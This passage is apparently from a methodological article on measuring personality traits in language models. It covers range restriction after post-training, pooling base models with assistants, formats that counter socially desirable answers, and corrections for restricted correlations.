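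These figures measure how far models are from people, not how far models are from each other. Two assistants can both become less human-like by changing in different directions, which would make them less similar to each other. The study therefore doesn't show that the average trait score shifted or that the variance between models fell.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, the nine-model study in Chinese and English from September 2026, reports that the models' scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness were generally higher and less spread out than those of 603,322 people. But the study included no base models, so it can't show that post-training narrowed the spread of scores.

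The same nine models differed significantly on 19 of 20 dimensions, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. The two results are compatible because the significance test compares gaps between models with variation between runs. If one model always scores 4.4 and another always scores 4.5, the difference will easily be significant, even though it is tiny by human standards.

### The closest test so far

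Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, come closest to testing range restriction directly. They gave the Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six base models and the six assistants made from them. Each model answered three times under every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), giving 27 sets of answers per model.

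The assistants were more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues report a difference in openness of about 1.5 standard deviations, but that number appears to come from a logistic regression, where it measures how strongly openness predicts that a model is an assistant. The assistants' scores also varied significantly less on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. Han and colleagues say in one place that variability fell by 40 percent across the Big Five, and in another that it fell by 60 to 66 percent across traits.

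This study therefore shows a shifted mean and a smaller overall variance, but the variance between models may not have shrunk. The comparison pools all 27 sets of answers from each model, so it mixes differences between models with the effects of prompts, temperature and chance. Han and colleagues interpret the result as greater stability. More consistent answers make a model easier to measure, whereas range restriction makes measurement harder.

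The reported 40 percent fall in the standard deviation could accompany either a rise or a fall in the reliability of a single set of answers. Suppose the total variance for base models is 1.00, with 0.30 between models and 0.70 within them, so that reliability is .30. The fall in the standard deviation reduces the total variance to 0.36. Reliability rises to .83 if the between-model part is still 0.30, but falls to .11 if that part is only 0.04.

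Self-regulation was more strongly related to the Big Five in the assistants than in the base models. Range restriction alone would have weakened these relations, so something else probably changed too. Less noise could have strengthened them, and so could a tendency to give desirable answers on both questionnaires.

A better analysis would average each model's 27 scores and compare the spread of the six base averages with that of the six assistant averages. But six models per group are too few for a clear answer. If the observed standard deviation were half as large among the assistants, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about .19 to 1.34, treating the two groups as independent. A study would need about 18 independent models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving.

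### Agreement at the extremes

Assistants may be nearly identical on some traits and quite different on others. In a study posted in May 2026, Krishna and colleagues tested nine models on 144 traits such as "structured", "playful" and "sycophantic". In each of 10,256 trials per model, they gave the model two traits and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A separate model judged which trait the response showed. The researchers then ranked each model's traits with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses.

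The average rank correlation between two models was .763. The models agreed most on the traits they expressed most, such as "structured", which ranked first in six of the nine models. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 9.2 for traits near the top, 15.7 for those near the bottom and 22.5 for those ranked 51st to 100th. It was 36.8 for "poetic" and 31.1 for "playful". Because the judge rated what the models wrote, a ceiling on questionnaire scores can't explain why the models agreed on the top traits.

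Using ranks instead of ratings may explain some of the pattern. Ratings usually cluster in the middle, where a small change moves a trait past many others. If a model's 144 ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, a 50-point rise moves a trait past about 28 others if it starts at the average, but only about two if it starts 200 points above. Averaging ranks across models has a similar effect, because a trait that ranks 1st in one model and 141st in another ends up in the middle group. Comparing the ratings directly would be a better test, and Krishna and colleagues have released their data.

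The study still suggests that narrowing is uneven, but it included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the agreement. Its comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 is more relevant to training, since the two probably share a base model. Their overall rankings correlated at .831, yet "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. Later training can evidently change a few traits a lot without changing the overall profile much.

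### Harder items and closer choices

When most models score near the top of a questionnaire, researchers can write items that fewer models fully endorse. "I ask before deleting a file, even when the user is in a hurry" should separate cautious assistants better than "I avoid unnecessary risks" does. Contreras wrote items specifically for assistants, covering 12 areas such as sycophantic agreement and whether a model treats instructions as fixed. Each area had 20 rating items, about half reverse-keyed, and five scenario-based items.

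However, these self-reports were on average almost unrelated to human ratings of the models' writing, so relevant items can increase the spread of self-descriptions without making them more accurate.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used a different format to counter socially desirable answers in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, so that no answer was clearly more flattering. Two language models had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. The respondent indicated on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate.

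Nine assistants answered questionnaires as each of 50 invented characters with known trait levels, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the assistants rated the statements one at a time, the instructions to impress significantly shifted the average in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With paired statements, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

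The paired format tracked the characters' assigned trait levels somewhat less well, though most correlations stayed at .50 or higher. Some of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Because the models played characters, the study doesn't show whether paired statements reveal more differences between models when no character is assigned.

Scoring is also harder, because if a researcher simply counts how often a model prefers statements about each trait, every model's trait scores add up to the same total. A high score on one trait then forces a lower score on another, which can create correlations between traits. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates each trait level separately, using answers from 50 characters per assistant. A study of unmodified models has only one respondent per model, so such a statistical model would be much harder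 to fit.

### Traits on which developers differ

A researcher can also study traits that developers have not all pushed in the same direction. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, the nine models differed most, relative to noise, on dominance and anti-egalitarianism, which both concern support for ranking some groups above others. The models failed to give a valid answer within five attempts on fewer than 3.4 percent of the items on these two traits, compared with 27 percent of the items on emotional stability.

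But much of that difference may come from one model, Kimi-K2, which scored highest on both dimensions and was involved in the strongest contrasts. A single model that scores far above the others on two tests can produce a large correlation between them, so a researcher should repeat the analysis without that model.

Choosing traits because they vary in a particular sample also exaggerates their spread, since some will have varied by chance. It is safer to choose them with one group of models and test them with another. Even then, a good result for playfulness is weak evidence about whether a caution questionnaire works.

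### Base models and the danger of pooling

Base models haven't had assistant training, so their scores may vary more than assistants' scores do, but that variation is useful only if their answers reflect something stable. Scores on two inventories were unrelated in the Llama 2 base models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested. Another base model, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, gave almost the same scores whatever biography the prompt contained. For each trait on the shorter inventory, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores across the biographies were identical. Scores from the instruction-tuned versions were closer to a normal distribution.

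The test format may be partly to blame. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 567-item clinical inventory so that a base model could answer by finishing a sentence with "true" or "false", and tested 41 language models with it. In the two families examined most closely, base versions' scores moved in the expected direction under different personas only about 4 percent less often than those of instruction-tuned versions. The study also used the inventory's built-in checks for inconsistent or indiscriminate answers, and excluded an assistant that answered "true" to 96 percent of the items. Researchers who want to use base models should probably start with a similar format and checks.

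Even with good answers, putting base models and assistants in one sample is dangerous. If post-training changes two traits, the traits will correlate across the combined sample, although they may be unrelated within each group. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations on both traits, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{r_w+d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}$$

where r_w is the correlation within each group, and the standard deviations are also those within the groups. Suppose the traits are unrelated within each group, and assistants score two standard deviations higher than base models on both. Each group's average is then one standard deviation from the overall average. The gap between the groups adds 1 to the covariance and 1 to each trait's variance, which was already 1. The correlation is 1/2, or .50.

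| Gap between groups | Within-group correlation of 0 | Within-group correlation of −.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −.50 |
| 1 standard deviation | .20 | −.20 |
| 2 standard deviations | .50 | .25 |

The last row shows that pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation. Even if base models make up only a tenth of the sample, a gap of two standard deviations produces a correlation of .26 between unrelated traits. Singh's *Biased Bivariate Correlations in Combined Survey Data Measured With Different Instruments* examines a similar problem in merged human surveys, where average responses differ because of the questions instead of the respondents.

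In a test of caution, post-training may raise both a model's questionnaire score and the share of risky requests it declines. The two measures would then correlate across a sample that pools base models and assistants, even if neither could distinguish a more cautious assistant from a less cautious one. The researcher should compute the correlation separately in each group, or subtract each group's average on each measure first.

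Researchers can also compare each assistant with its base model. They subtract the base model's score from the assistant's on both the questionnaire and the behavioral test, then correlate the two changes across pairs. The correlation shows whether the models whose questionnaire scores rose most also changed most in behavior, and the subtraction removes stable differences between models that existed before post-training. But each change contains the errors of two scores, so it is often less reliable than either score alone.

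### Training checkpoints

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could show when any narrowing happens. Plisiecki and colleagues recommend experiments on open models whose checkpoints are available. A researcher could test several model families before post-training and after each stage of it, and compute the standard deviation between families each time. If it falls while the scores remain equally reliable relative to their spread, the models have probably become more alike on whatever the test measures. If it falls on the questionnaire but not on a behavior test, the more likely explanation is a ceiling on scores or socially desirable answering.

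In this design, each model family counts as one subject. Twenty checkpoints of one model would show in detail how it changes, but they are too closely related to show whether different developers' models converge. Few developers release every stage, so it would be difficult to find even the 18 or so independent families that the earlier calculation requires. Checkpoints seem more promising for explaining how a trait changes than for supplying many new subjects.

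### Why the standard correction may not apply

Thorndike's formula can also estimate the correlation at full spread from a restricted one. In the notation used above, the version in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* is

$$R=\frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2/u^2}}$$

When the spread is half the original, the formula corrects an observed correlation of .35 back to .60. But calculating u requires the standard deviation in an unrestricted population. In hiring, where psychologists often use the formula, that population is fairly clear. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that it is everyone who applied for the job, though even there the necessary data are often missing.

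Post-training changed every assistant rather than selecting some from a larger group with more varied traits, so assistants have no equivalent of the rejected applicants. Base models could serve as the reference instead, but their extra variation may be noise. Older assistants or persona-prompted models could also serve, but older assistants differ in capability too, and how much persona-prompted models vary depends on which personas the researcher writes.

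Suppose the standard deviation of a trait score is 0.2 points among models and 0.7 among people, and a study of 25 models finds a correlation of .20. With people as the reference group, the formula raises the correlation to .58 and widens its 95% interval from [−.21, .55] to [−.60, .92]. The corrected value describes hypothetical models that vary as much as people do, so it isn't the strong support for the questionnaire that it appears to be.

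The formula also assumes that selection depended directly on the questionnaire score, which Le and Schmidt (2006) note is rare. Post-training presumably changes the models' underlying tendencies, which the questionnaire measures with error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and correlates .60 with a behavior test, halving the real differences in the trait while all errors stay the same lowers the correlation to .29. Even a researcher who knew the original spread of questionnaire scores would get only .43 from the formula.

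Finally, the correction assumes that the two tests are linearly related, with equal scatter along the line. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* points out that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. This is reassuring when the reference population is known, but it doesn't help a researcher choose one.

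Rescaling the scores doesn't restore the lost spread either. Vasiliuk and colleagues converted their results to a scale on which language models have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A gap of 0.2 on the original scale could become 10 points, which makes models easier to compare, but the conversion doesn't change any correlations.

The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing among current assistants, because it reflects the actual spread of their scores. A researcher making a broader claim can report the uncorrected correlation with each test's standard deviation and reliability, then show how the corrected value changes under several explicit assumptions about the full spread.
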